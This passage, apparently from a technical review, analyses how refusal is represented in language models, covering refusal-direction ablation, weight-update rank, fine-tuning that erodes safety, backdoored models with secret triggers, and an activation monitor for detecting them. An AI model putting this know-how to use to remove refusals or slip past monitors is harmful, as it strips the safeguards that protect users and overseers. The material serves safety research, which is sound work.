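Row i of P contains the model's predictions for prompt i, and the columns of W are the output vectors. Row i of E has a 1 for the first token of the target reply and zeros elsewhere, so E is the part that the choice of refusals determines directly.

The stable rank of E has a simple formula. No reply begins with two different tokens, so the columns of E are orthogonal. The squared length of each column is the number of replies that begin with its token, which makes the singular values the square roots of these counts. The squared singular values add up to N, and the largest is the count of the most common opening. Therefore

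stable rank of E = N / (largest count) = 1 / (largest token frequency)

| First tokens of 80 refusals | Largest frequency | Stable rank of E |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 1 |
| Four groups of 20 | 25% | 4 |
| Groups of 40, 20 and 20 | 50% | 2 |

The last case has three different openings but a stable rank of only 2, because half the refusals share one opening. For a given number of openings, the stable rank is highest when equal numbers of refusals use each one.

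A higher rank in E need not produce a higher rank in the middle layers, where researchers usually find the refusal direction. The predictions in P and the similarities between output vectors can obscure the differences between openings. Each layer also transforms the gradient as it passes back through the network. Labunets proves that if a layer applied the same invertible linear map to every prompt's gradient, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the map's largest stretch divided by its smallest. A κ of 3 therefore allows up to a ninefold change in one layer. Real transformations also vary between prompts, so experiments are needed to determine whether the effect reaches the middle layers.

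### Tests without further training

Labunets tested the account on OLMo 2 1B Instruct, an open chat model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The first test used 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with replies beginning with "I". Labunets replaced those refusals with phrases drawn from pools of 1 to 16, each phrase with a different first token, and computed the gradients. The prompts and weights stayed the same, so only the target replies could change the result. Larger pools generally raised the stable rank of the gradients from layer 7 through the last layer. The stable rank at layer 7 was about 2.3 times that at the last layer. This is good evidence that the openings of the target replies affect the rank of the gradients, but the test did not train the model on those replies.

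Training changes weights, and activations change only as a result. In a second test, Labunets therefore took one very small training step on each of 60 prompts, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the weights. For comparison, Labunets computed the refusal activations, meaning the activations on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The two sets agreed in several ways:

- At layer 7, a step towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction on average. A step towards a compliant reply or random English words moved them the opposite way.
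- The stable ranks of the changes and of the refusal activations were close, at about 1 to 3 across the prompt sets.
- The remaining directions of variation overlapped only partly. At layer 7, the overlap depended more on the prompt set than on whether the target was a refusal.

The strongest direction of the changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so only about 31% of its squared length lay along the refusal direction. The test also used the finished chat model. A model that already uses a direction to refuse would probably move along it when trained to refuse more, so the agreement doesn't prove that similar steps earlier in training created the direction. The low stable ranks are less surprising because Labunets didn't subtract the average row first, and a large shared shift can keep the rank low, as in Nakamura's matrices.

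In a third test, Labunets chose groups of 80 refused prompts whose refusals in the dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. Groups with more openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank, and removing a single direction had less effect on them. This result is only a correlation, because the groups also contained different prompts, and more varied requests could themselves produce more varied activations.

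### Fine-tuning with 1 to 16 openings

In the strongest test, Labunets changed the training data by pairing 40 harmless chemistry questions that the chat model normally answered with refusals. Labunets then trained separate copies of the model on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, dividing the questions among the tokens as evenly as possible. By the formula above, the targets had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13.3, respectively.

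The copies learned at different speeds, and a model that refuses less often has fewer refusals to lose, so Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. At these checkpoints, copies trained with more openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers. They also lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the difference-in-means direction. The largest fall in the refusal rate from removing the direction at any checkpoint was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. The fall was largest when the refusal rate first reached its maximum, and became smaller with further training.

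Because Labunets controlled the openings, the experiment supports the claim that varied openings cause both the higher rank and the greater resistance. It doesn't show that the higher rank causes the resistance. Models trained on varied refusals may learn several ways to start a refusal, which could protect them whatever the rank of their activations. The phrases also differed after the first token, and the copies took different numbers of training steps. Two of Nakamura's small networks had nearly the same rank but very different robustness, which is another reason not to treat rank as the cause. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change the rank while keeping the refusals the same.

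### When the refusal direction starts to work

Labunets used 60 AdvBench prompts to compare published checkpoints from each stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. The base model rarely refused, and removing its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly everything, and removing the direction reduced its refusals. The reduction was much larger after preference optimisation and in the later reinforcement-learning checkpoints.

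However, the directions from all the fine-tuned checkpoints were closely aligned, and their stable ranks were similar. So the effect of removing a direction can change a lot even when the rank hardly changes. The comparison can't identify the cause, because the stages differed in data, objective and number of updates.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three other base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, refused an average of 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions averaged 90% and 3%. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat version raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

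Text by earlier chatbots in the pretraining data may be one source of that mechanism, but LLaMA 1, whose data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version, and removing a single direction did not stop them. Kissane and colleagues caution that refusal rates in base models depend heavily on the prompt format. A comment on their post reports that Pythia 12B, a base model with publicly known training data, refused 13% of harmful requests with a simple format and all of them when the prompt described a polite assistant. Many of the refusals with the polite-assistant prompt were statements that the model was incapable or had not understood.

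A base model's refusals can also depend on how its reply begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first few tokens of Olmo-3-7B's replies without changing its weights. Starting with "I'm sorry" made the base model refuse harmless requests as well as unsafe ones, and made its later activations more similar to those on refusals in the training data. Starting with a paragraph break and "Okay" made it refuse more selectively, and it gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of unsafe requests. A base model can therefore be able to refuse even if it seldom starts a refusal by itself.

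Arditi and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts along the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, which suggests that safety training reuses an existing representation. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal direction computed from a base model, as a difference in means, differed from the trained model's, while the truthfulness direction stayed nearly the same. Refusal directions from trained models worked in base models, but those from base models had limited effect in trained ones. A likely reason is that the base model's direction mainly reflects harmfulness and topic, which later layers do not yet reliably connect to refusal. If so, Labunets's account would explain how training strengthens that connection, but not where the representation of harm comes from.

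### Fewer dimensions or a higher rank

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) seem to recommend a lower rank instead. They argue that wide models represent abstract concepts more linearly, which makes those concepts easier to change with a single vector. In their tests, linear probes for positive and negative emotion were more accurate in models wider than about 2,000 dimensions. The models also differed in family and overall size, so width may not be the cause.

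They tried two changes to existing chat models, each followed by fine-tuning that included refusals. The first projects the vectors that one attention head per layer uses to compare tokens onto 64 or 96 dimensions, roughly preserving distances. The second inserts a bottleneck after an early layer, which squeezes the activation into half as many dimensions and expands it again. They then tested whether models still refused harmful requests under steering against refusal. The controls had the same fine-tuning without the change:

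| Model | Original | Control for projection | Projection | Control for bottleneck | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 66% | 94% | 55% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41% | 37% | 90% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen2 7B | 11% | 14% | 89% | 8% | 23% |

The projection worked in all three models, but it made them do poorly on school mathematics, summaries of conversations and database queries. The bottleneck largely preserved performance on such tasks, but had little effect in Qwen2.

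Teo and colleagues support the approach with a bound from learning theory on how well linear classifiers can fit random labels. For N examples in D dimensions, this ability grows at most in proportion to √(D/N). Even 2,048 dimensions are enough to separate a few hundred prompts perfectly, so the bound doesn't show that refusal stops being linear in the narrower models.

The results don't conflict with Labunets's, because Teo and colleagues limit the dimensions available to parts of the network, while Labunets raises the number of directions in which refusal activations vary. A 2,048-dimensional space can hold refusal activations with a stable rank of 1 or 13. Neither change by Teo and colleagues narrows the whole residual stream, because the projection affects only comparisons inside one attention head per layer, and the layers after the bottleneck can write to every dimension again. Both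 approaches aim to stop a single vector from controlling refusal. Teo and colleagues did not measure the stable rank of refusal activations, so their changes may have raised it.

### Limits of a one-billion-parameter case study

Labunets's evidence comes from one small model family and small sets of English prompts. The derivation covers only supervised training on the first token of a refusal. It leaves out later tokens, and it also leaves out preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, the stages after which removing the direction had its largest effects. The fine-tuning experiment taught a chat model that could already refuse to decline 40 chemistry questions, which is much easier than teaching a base model to refuse harmful requests of every kind. In each test, Labunets used the same prompts to estimate the direction and to measure refusal after removing it, so the results don't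 show how well such directions transfer to new requests.

If the larger Qwen3 models were trained on refusals with more varied openings, this account could explain why removing one direction had so little effect on them. Testing this would require the refusal data from those models, or a repeat of the fine-tuning experiment at a larger scale.

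## The rank of weight changes

Training changes a model's activations by changing its weights, so researchers also measure the rank of the weight changes. This rank can be much lower or much higher than the rank of the activation changes.

### From weights to activations

Suppose a layer multiplies an activation a by a weight matrix W, and training replaces W with W + ΔW. On the same activation, the output changes by ΔWa. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the singular value decomposition of ΔW, which splits this change into parts:

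ΔWa = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

If ΔW has rank one, only the first term is present, so the output changes along u₁ for every input. The input affects only the size and sign of the change. For example, let σ₁ = 2, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (1, 0). The activation (3, 4) has a component of 5 along v₁, so the output changes by (10, 0). The activation (4, −3) has a component of zero along v₁, so its output stays the same.

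As with LoRA, later nonlinear steps can spread the change over more dimensions. Suppose a rank-one update adds (1, 1) to the two numbers entering a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If those numbers were originally (1, −2) for one prompt and (−2, 1) for another, the outputs change by (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the change has rank two after the ReLU. Training also usually updates several matrices in every layer, and each update can change the activations in a different direction.

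A high-rank weight change can cause a low-rank activation change. If the columns of X are the activations on a set of prompts, a weight change ΔW changes the outputs by ΔWX, and the rank of this product can't exceed the rank of X. For example, adding 0.1 to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is a full-rank change, but if all the activations lie on one line, the changes in output do too.

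Activations can change even at a layer whose weights stay the same. If earlier layers have changed the input from a to a′, the total change in output is

(W + ΔW)a′ − Wa = ΔWa′ + W(a′ − a)

The second term carries forward the changes from earlier layers, whatever the rank of ΔW. An activation difference measured at layer 20 therefore combines the effects of weight changes in all earlier layers.

### How few directions are enough for safety

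Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early claim that safety depends on a small part of a model's weights. In Llama 2 chat models, they found that about 3% of the individual weights or, in a separate analysis, about 2.5% of the weight matrices' rank-one components contribute to refusals but not to general ability. Without these parts, the models lost much of their safety but kept most of their general ability. Freezing these parts during later fine-tuning gave little protection, which suggests that fine-tuning can make a model less safe by changing other weights.

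In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead studied the alignment update, the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its base model. They aligned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B themselves, using direct preference optimisation with up to 65,600 examples. They then added only the k strongest singular directions of each weight matrix's update to the base weights. They tested the resulting models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

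Six directions per matrix were enough to match the full update's safety in the Llama model with the most alignment data, and three were enough in the other models. Perin and colleagues call this number the effective rank, but it is based on behaviour and can be very different from a threshold effective rank. In the Llama models, the ten strongest directions accounted for 39% to 47% of the update's norm, which is about 15% to 22% of its squared size. 2,000 directions accounted for only about 93%, so a 95% threshold would give a rank above 2,000. The update is therefore high-rank by size, even though a few of its directions are enough for safe replies on this test.

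The test counted a reply with a score of 4 as safe, and a model that refused everything could also pass. Keeping three or six directions shows only that they are enough to produce safe replies, and other directions of the update might produce them too.

Perin and colleagues also tried strengthening the chosen directions by adding their part of the update again at 1.25 times its original size. In the Llama model with the most alignment data, the share of unsafe replies after later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions was 7% with this change and 52% without it. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it was 0% instead of 11%, and accuracy on the mathematics hardly changed. Strengthening the entire update made the model write nonsense at lower strengths. In the Llama model with the least alignment data, however, fine-tuning on a few examples meant to make it obey every request led to 81% unsafe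 replies with the strengthened directions and 69% without them.

Their account of why fine-tuning weakens safety is less convincing. They measured the share of the norm of the total weight change from the base model that lay in the alignment update's ten strongest directions. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this share fell from 39–47% to 17–22%, and it fell least in the model that stayed safest. But the share can fall without any loss in those directions. For example, if an alignment update has a norm of 10 and its component in those directions has a norm of 4, the share is 40%. If fine-tuning then adds a change of norm 17.3, orthogonal to both the update and those directions, the total norm rises to 20 and the share drops to 20%, although the component in those directions is unchanged.

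### Whether those directions are specific to safety

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether the strongest directions of an alignment update matter only for safety. They computed this update from the published base and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful replies, and compared the resulting weight changes with the alignment update.

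One comparison used energy kept, the share of a weight change's squared size that lies in a subspace. If T is the new change to a matrix and P projects onto the k strongest output directions of the alignment update, then

energy kept = ‖PT‖² / ‖T‖²

where ‖T‖² is the sum of the squares of T's entries. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps a share of k/d on average. The alignment directions kept about as much energy as random ones, whether the model was learning mathematics or harmful replies.

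The effects on behaviour were different. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each change that lay in the chosen subspace and tested the model again. The table gives the share of the full change in mathematics accuracy or harmfulness that remained when they kept half the directions, calculated from their scores:

| Model | Mathematics, alignment directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
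|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

The alignment directions strengthened the learning of both harmfulness and mathematics more than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions have a large effect on behaviour in general and are not specific to safety. In most of the models, however, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness, which casts some doubt on that conclusion. Rounding and chance could explain part of the difference, because the gains in mathematics were small (only seven percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B).

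In another test, one-fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the alignment directions from the resulting weight change reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy, whereas removing directions specific to safety should have left mathematics accuracy intact. Compared with removing random directions, removing the alignment directions lowered mathematics accuracy more and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

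Ponkshe and colleagues also measured subspace overlap between pairs of weight changes. For each change, they took enough singular directions to reach a chosen share of its squared size. The two subspaces can have different dimensions, k₁ and k₂, so the researchers divided the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles by the smaller dimension. The result is 1 if one subspace contains the other, and it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d for random subspaces. All pairs overlapped more than this random average. The mathematics update and the harmful update overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the greatest overlap should have been between the alignment update and the harmful update, because they change safety in opposite ways. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model, which might explain their overlap. But in versions that the researchers had trained only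 for safety, the safety update and the mathematics update overlapped most, and a common starting point can't explain that.

They found no distinct safety subspace in activations either. The activation subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with the subspace for mathematics problems. This is weak evidence against a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If harmless prompts clustered at −5 along some direction and harmful ones at +5, both sets would lie on the same line and their overlap would be 1, but a linear probe could still separate them perfectly.

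The results of Perin and Ponkshe are compatible, because a few directions can be enough for safety without being specific to it. Suppose later layers respond strongly to one direction u. Alignment training could add the rank-one update σuvᵀ, where v detects harmful requests, and mathematics training could add σuwᵀ, where w detects equations. The first update alone would make the model refuse. But both updates write along u, so a projection onto u would keep both and could not be used to distinguish safety from mathematics. The updates differ only in their input directions, v and w, and both studies project only onto output directions.

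Ponkshe and colleagues also tested larger subspaces than Perin and colleagues. Their smallest had 1% of the possible directions, or about 40 in a matrix 4,096 wide, while Perin and colleagues kept three to six. The published aligned models had also learned much more than safety, so their strongest directions may reflect general changes such as learning to follow instructions. A direct test would project updates from training on mathematics and on harmful data onto the same three to six directions that restored safety in Perin and colleagues' models.

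### Why the full matrix shows so little

The rank of a full weight matrix is almost no help in working out what post-training did to it. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after 29 stages of post-training. For each matrix, they sorted the singular values by size and computed the cosine similarity between the lists from before and after training. The average was above 0.9999 at every stage, even where training had changed the weights by 29% of their norm.

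A matrix can change a great deal and keep the same singular values. The matrices with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and rows (0, −1), (2, 0) both have singular values 2 and 1, but the first maps the input (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the second maps it to (0, 2), which is orthogonal. The cosine between two lists of singular values also changes little when only the small values differ. Doubling the last value in (100, 10, 1) gives (100, 10, 2), and the cosine between the two lists is 0.99995.

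The stable rank of the full weight matrices also shows little of the change, so one has to examine the difference between the matrices before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning of MiMo 7B raised the stable rank of its weight matrices only from 178.5 to 184.3, although the differences had an average stable rank of 382. Across all comparisons, the differences had stable ranks from about 7 to 382.

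Qi and colleagues split this difference into three parts, using the singular value decomposition of the original matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. They first write the update in terms of the original singular directions:

P = UᵀΔWV

The diagonal entries of P change how strongly each original input direction produces its matching output direction. The off-diagonal entries connect input directions to output directions other than their matching ones. If the matrix is not square, there can also be a remainder involving input directions that the original matrix mapped to zero or output directions that it never produced.

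A matrix with rows (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) turns two numbers into three, the last of which is always zero. Training might add to it an update with rows (0.5, 0.2), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.6). The 0.5 is the diagonal part, which strengthens an existing connection. The 0.2 and 0.4 are the off-diagonal part, which mixes existing directions. The 0.6 is the remainder, which allows the third output to be nonzero. The three parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole update. The diagonal part makes up 31% of that total, the off-diagonal part 25% and the remainder 44%.

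To find out which parts of the update matter, Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part from the trained models and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 stages where training had improved the average score by at least one point, the score after removal stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The diagonal part usually made up at most 1.1% of the update's squared size, so removing it left most updates nearly unchanged, which makes the small effect on scores less surprising.

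Only two of the tested stages had a large diagonal part, and they gave opposite results. In a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B, the diagonal made up 15% of the update. Removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2. In a small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the diagonal made up 20% of the update. Removing it lowered the score by 20.3 points, compared with 5.0 for a random part, and the model often got stuck reconsidering its answer. The experiment shows that models can usually do without the diagonal part, but not that changes in singular values are generally unimportant. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show which part matters for refusal.

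### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change the weights differently. They studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. In three Qwen models, this training hardly changed the singular values and only slightly rotated the subspace of the strongest singular directions. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Models trained by preference optimisation resembled those trained by reinforcement learning.

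Their explanation is that each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model's predictions close to what they were, which limits how far the weights can move. Known bounds then limit the changes in singular values and directions. If s is the largest singular value of ΔW, no singular value of W can change by more than s. The largest angle θ by which the subspace of the top k directions rotates satisfies

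sin θ ≤ s / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

These bounds apply to every training method, so any small update leaves the singular values nearly unchanged. Reinforcement-learning updates tend to be much smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 0.6% to 29% of their norm, while reinforcement learning or preference optimisation afterwards changed them by 0.03% to 0.7%. Update size could therefore explain much of the contrast between the methods. Comparing updates of equal size would show whether the method also matters.

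Qi and colleagues dispute that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave distinct traces. The diagonal part made up at most 1.1% of the update in 9 of 11 stages of supervised fine-tuning and in nearly all stages of reinforcement learning, so its share does not distinguish the two methods. The disagreement comes partly from the use of different measures, since both groups studied the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B. Qi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.99993 between the model's lists of singular values before and after fine-tuning, whereas Zhu and colleagues report a marked change. A cosine ignores uniform scaling. If every singular value grew by 8%, the cosine would be exactly 1, but Zhu and colleagues' measure, the length of the change divided by the length of the original list, would be 8%.

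Qi and colleagues' most striking evidence is a comparison of two versions of Qwen3 14B, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. The off-diagonal parts of the two models' updates had a cosine of 0.98, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the training method hardly affects the direction of the update if the data and computation are matched. But they measured both updates relative to Qwen3-14B, which was already post-trained, while Zhu and colleagues list both models as trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. If Zhu and colleagues are right, both measured updates contain the same large difference between Qwen3-14B and its base model, which could make them nearly identical regardless of the training method.

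Two other figures suggest this happened. Zhu and colleagues found that 68% of the weights in the version trained by reinforcement learning were identical to those in Qwen3-14B-Base, which would be very unlikely if training had started from another model. Qi and colleagues measured a weight change of about 8% for that version, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% for four other models that went straight to reinforcement learning. The only other model with a change of about 8% is a web-research agent, for which the two papers also list different starting models.

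Zhu and colleagues provide further evidence that reinforcement learning favours certain weights. They call a weight principal if it is among the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of its matrix. When they restricted reinforcement learning to the principal half of the weights, training progressed more slowly than in any other variant. When they restricted it to the non-principal weights and the smallest ones, together about 70% of the total, training closely tracked an unrestricted run. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning doesn't depend on principal weights, but it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning would behave differently under the same restrictions.

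Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, report a larger change than either group. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions, the largest singular values grew and the strongest singular directions became nearly orthogonal to the original ones, while the weaker directions stayed similar. However, they matched directions by their position when ordered by singular value, so two directions that only swapped places would count as orthogonal.

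### Monitoring activations with weight differences

Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest directions of a weight difference to monitor a fine-tuned model. Their method, WeightWatch, needs the weights of the fine-tuned model and of the model it came from, but no examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. It works in four steps:

1. In each layer, take the weight difference for the two matrices that write directly to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP.
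2. Find the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The rate of false alarms falls as the monitor processes more ordinary conversations. If n conversations come from the same source, each is equally likely to contain the highest value for a given direction, so the newest one sets a new high with probability 1/n, and a new low with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 100,000 conversations the bound is about 2.6%. The actual rate can be lower, because one unusual conversation may set records along many directions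 at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of conversations containing the trigger by the end of the reply, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that also appeared in the ordinary conversations. These rates apply to the first use of a trigger, because each alarm widens the range and a later use may go unnoticed.

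The method also detected conversations about topics that models had been trained to forget, but less reliably. It flagged 91% of these conversations for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95% for one trained to block harmful content, and 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security. A behaviour may not be prominent among the strongest directions of a weight difference, so a monitor that checks only those directions can miss it.

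Zhong and Raghunathan then applied the method to three ordinary instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 describe each direction from the conversations with the most extreme values along it. The descriptions mentioned refusals for 5.5% of the directions in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and 1.6% in OLMo 7B. They mentioned multilingual text for about half or more of the directions in each model. The 67 refusal-related directions in Llama may represent fewer than 67 separate dimensions of refusal, because directions from different layers may carry the same signal. The mixture of topics still supports Ponkshe and colleagues' view that the strongest directions of a full alignment update are not specific to safety.

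## The refusal direction during later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model again for a particular task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The model's harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests it answered with unsafe content, rose from 6% to 75%. The training damaged general knowledge much less, with the MMLU score falling from 69% to 55%. Harmful compliance still reached 53% when they chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. It was lower with LoRA, at 2% after 100 examples and 45% after 5,000. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), the safety score of Qwen3 8B similarly fell from about 5 to below 1 during training on 5,000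 harmless instructions.

### Rotation, weaker activation or overriding

The refusal direction may rotate during fine-tuning, so that later layers respond to it less. Alternatively, the direction may stay the same while harmful prompts produce a smaller component along it. The component may also remain but be overridden by later layers.

Let δ₀ be the difference in means before the extra fine-tuning and δₜ the difference at a later checkpoint, with directions r̂₀ and r̂ₜ. The cosine r̂₀·r̂ₜ measures rotation. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the old direction is

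r̂₀·δₜ = ‖δₜ‖ (r̂₀·r̂ₜ)

and it shrinks if the direction rotates or if the two averages move closer together.

For example, suppose that harmless prompts always average (0, 0), harmful ones average (4, 0) at first, and the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 3. Each change in the table makes the model answer the average harmful prompt:

| Change | Harmful average | Threshold | Cosine with old direction | Gap along old direction |
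|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rotation | (2.4, 3.2) | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Weaker activation | (2, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Overriding | (4, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A low cosine indicates that the refusal direction has rotated. If the cosine is still 1, a smaller gap indicates weaker activation, while an unchanged gap suggests that later layers are overriding the signal. Researchers can test the diagnosis by setting the first coordinate back to 4 while the fine-tuned model runs. This would restore refusals if the direction had rotated or its activation had weakened, but not if later layers were overriding the signal.

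Later layers can also adapt to the new direction. If they triggered refusal whenever the component along (0.6, 0.8) exceeded 3, the model with the rotated direction would still refuse, even though the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.6. Rotation therefore weakens refusal only if later layers still depend on the old direction.

### Constraining the old direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked how the refusal direction rotated in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B during fine-tuning. They trained each model with LoRA for ten passes through 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. At successive checkpoints, they recomputed the difference in means at every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original. The direction rotated in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. Rotation tended to increase with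 depth in the Llama models but was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

To find out whether this drift causes the loss of refusals, they added a penalty called ProCon to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + α Σ |r̂₀·xₜ − r̂₀·x₀|

Here x₀ and xₜ are the activations at the same token of a training reply, before training and at the current step. The sum covers all layers and all tokens of the reply. One version used a weak penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout. Another used a strong penalty (α of 1 or 2) during a warm-up stage, then ordinary training. A third version added 1,000 safety examples, because harmless data lie mostly on one side of the refusal direction and may constrain it poorly.

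The table gives the average success rate of two sets of harmful requests and four jailbreak methods:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Warm-up penalty and safety examples | 13% | 9% | 18% |

Accuracy on reasoning problems stayed within one percentage point of its level under ordinary fine-tuning in every case. In Llama 2, the safety examples without the penalty lowered the success rate only to 35%, so the penalty contributed to the best result.

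ProCon also kept the cosines closer to 1, which supports the idea that drift contributes to the loss of safety. However, the penalty limits change only in the component along the old direction, so the direction itself can still rotate. If the harmful average moved from (4, 0) to (4, 4), that component would stay the same but the cosine would fall to 0.71. The penalty may also work partly by slowing change in general, particularly early in training. Applying an equally strong penalty along an unrelated direction would help separate these explanations.

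### Movement relative to a cone, and movement of the cone

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use a concept cone from the original model instead of a single direction. If the columns of B₀ are the k orthogonal unit vectors that generate the cone, and h is the activation on a harmful prompt, two of their measures are

projected magnitude = ‖B₀ᵀh‖

alignment = ‖B₀ᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

They define alignment as the cosine between h and its projection onto the cone's subspace, which simplifies to this ratio. Both measures keep the original cone fixed. To see whether the cone itself moves, they estimate a new one from the fine-tuned model and compute

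cone drift = 1 − (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k

where the θ's are the principal angles between the two subspaces. If two planes have cosines of 1 and 0.6, the drift is 0.2. A fourth measure, interference, concerns the change Δh that a gradient step on the training task would favour:

interference = ‖B₀B₀ᵀΔh‖ / ‖Δh‖

They applied these measures to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in a stress test with ten harmful training examples. The control was ReFT, which freezes the weights and learns small edits to the activations. RefusalGuard adds a penalty to ReFT of λ times the squared length of each edit's component in the original cone's subspace.

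| Measure | Before | ReFT | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Projected magnitude, relative to start | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Cone drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Harmful compliance | 7% | 41% | 12% |

With ReFT alone, harmful prompts activated the old subspace less and the re-estimated cone moved away from it, so the results fit both weaker activation and rotation. Alignment fell by 31% and projected magnitude by 32%, so the activations' total length hardly changed, and the two measures are almost the same evidence counted twice. Interference ignores the sign of a change, so it would also be high if training strengthened refusal.

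The drift starts at zero because the original cone is compared with itself. A cone search can begin from random directions, so a second search in the unchanged model might find a different cone. The drift between those two cones would be a better baseline than zero.

The alignment values are also surprisingly high. An alignment of 0.91 means that 83% of an activation's squared length lies in the cone's four-dimensional subspace. An activation must also represent the prompt's topic and wording, so this subspace probably isn't specific to refusal.

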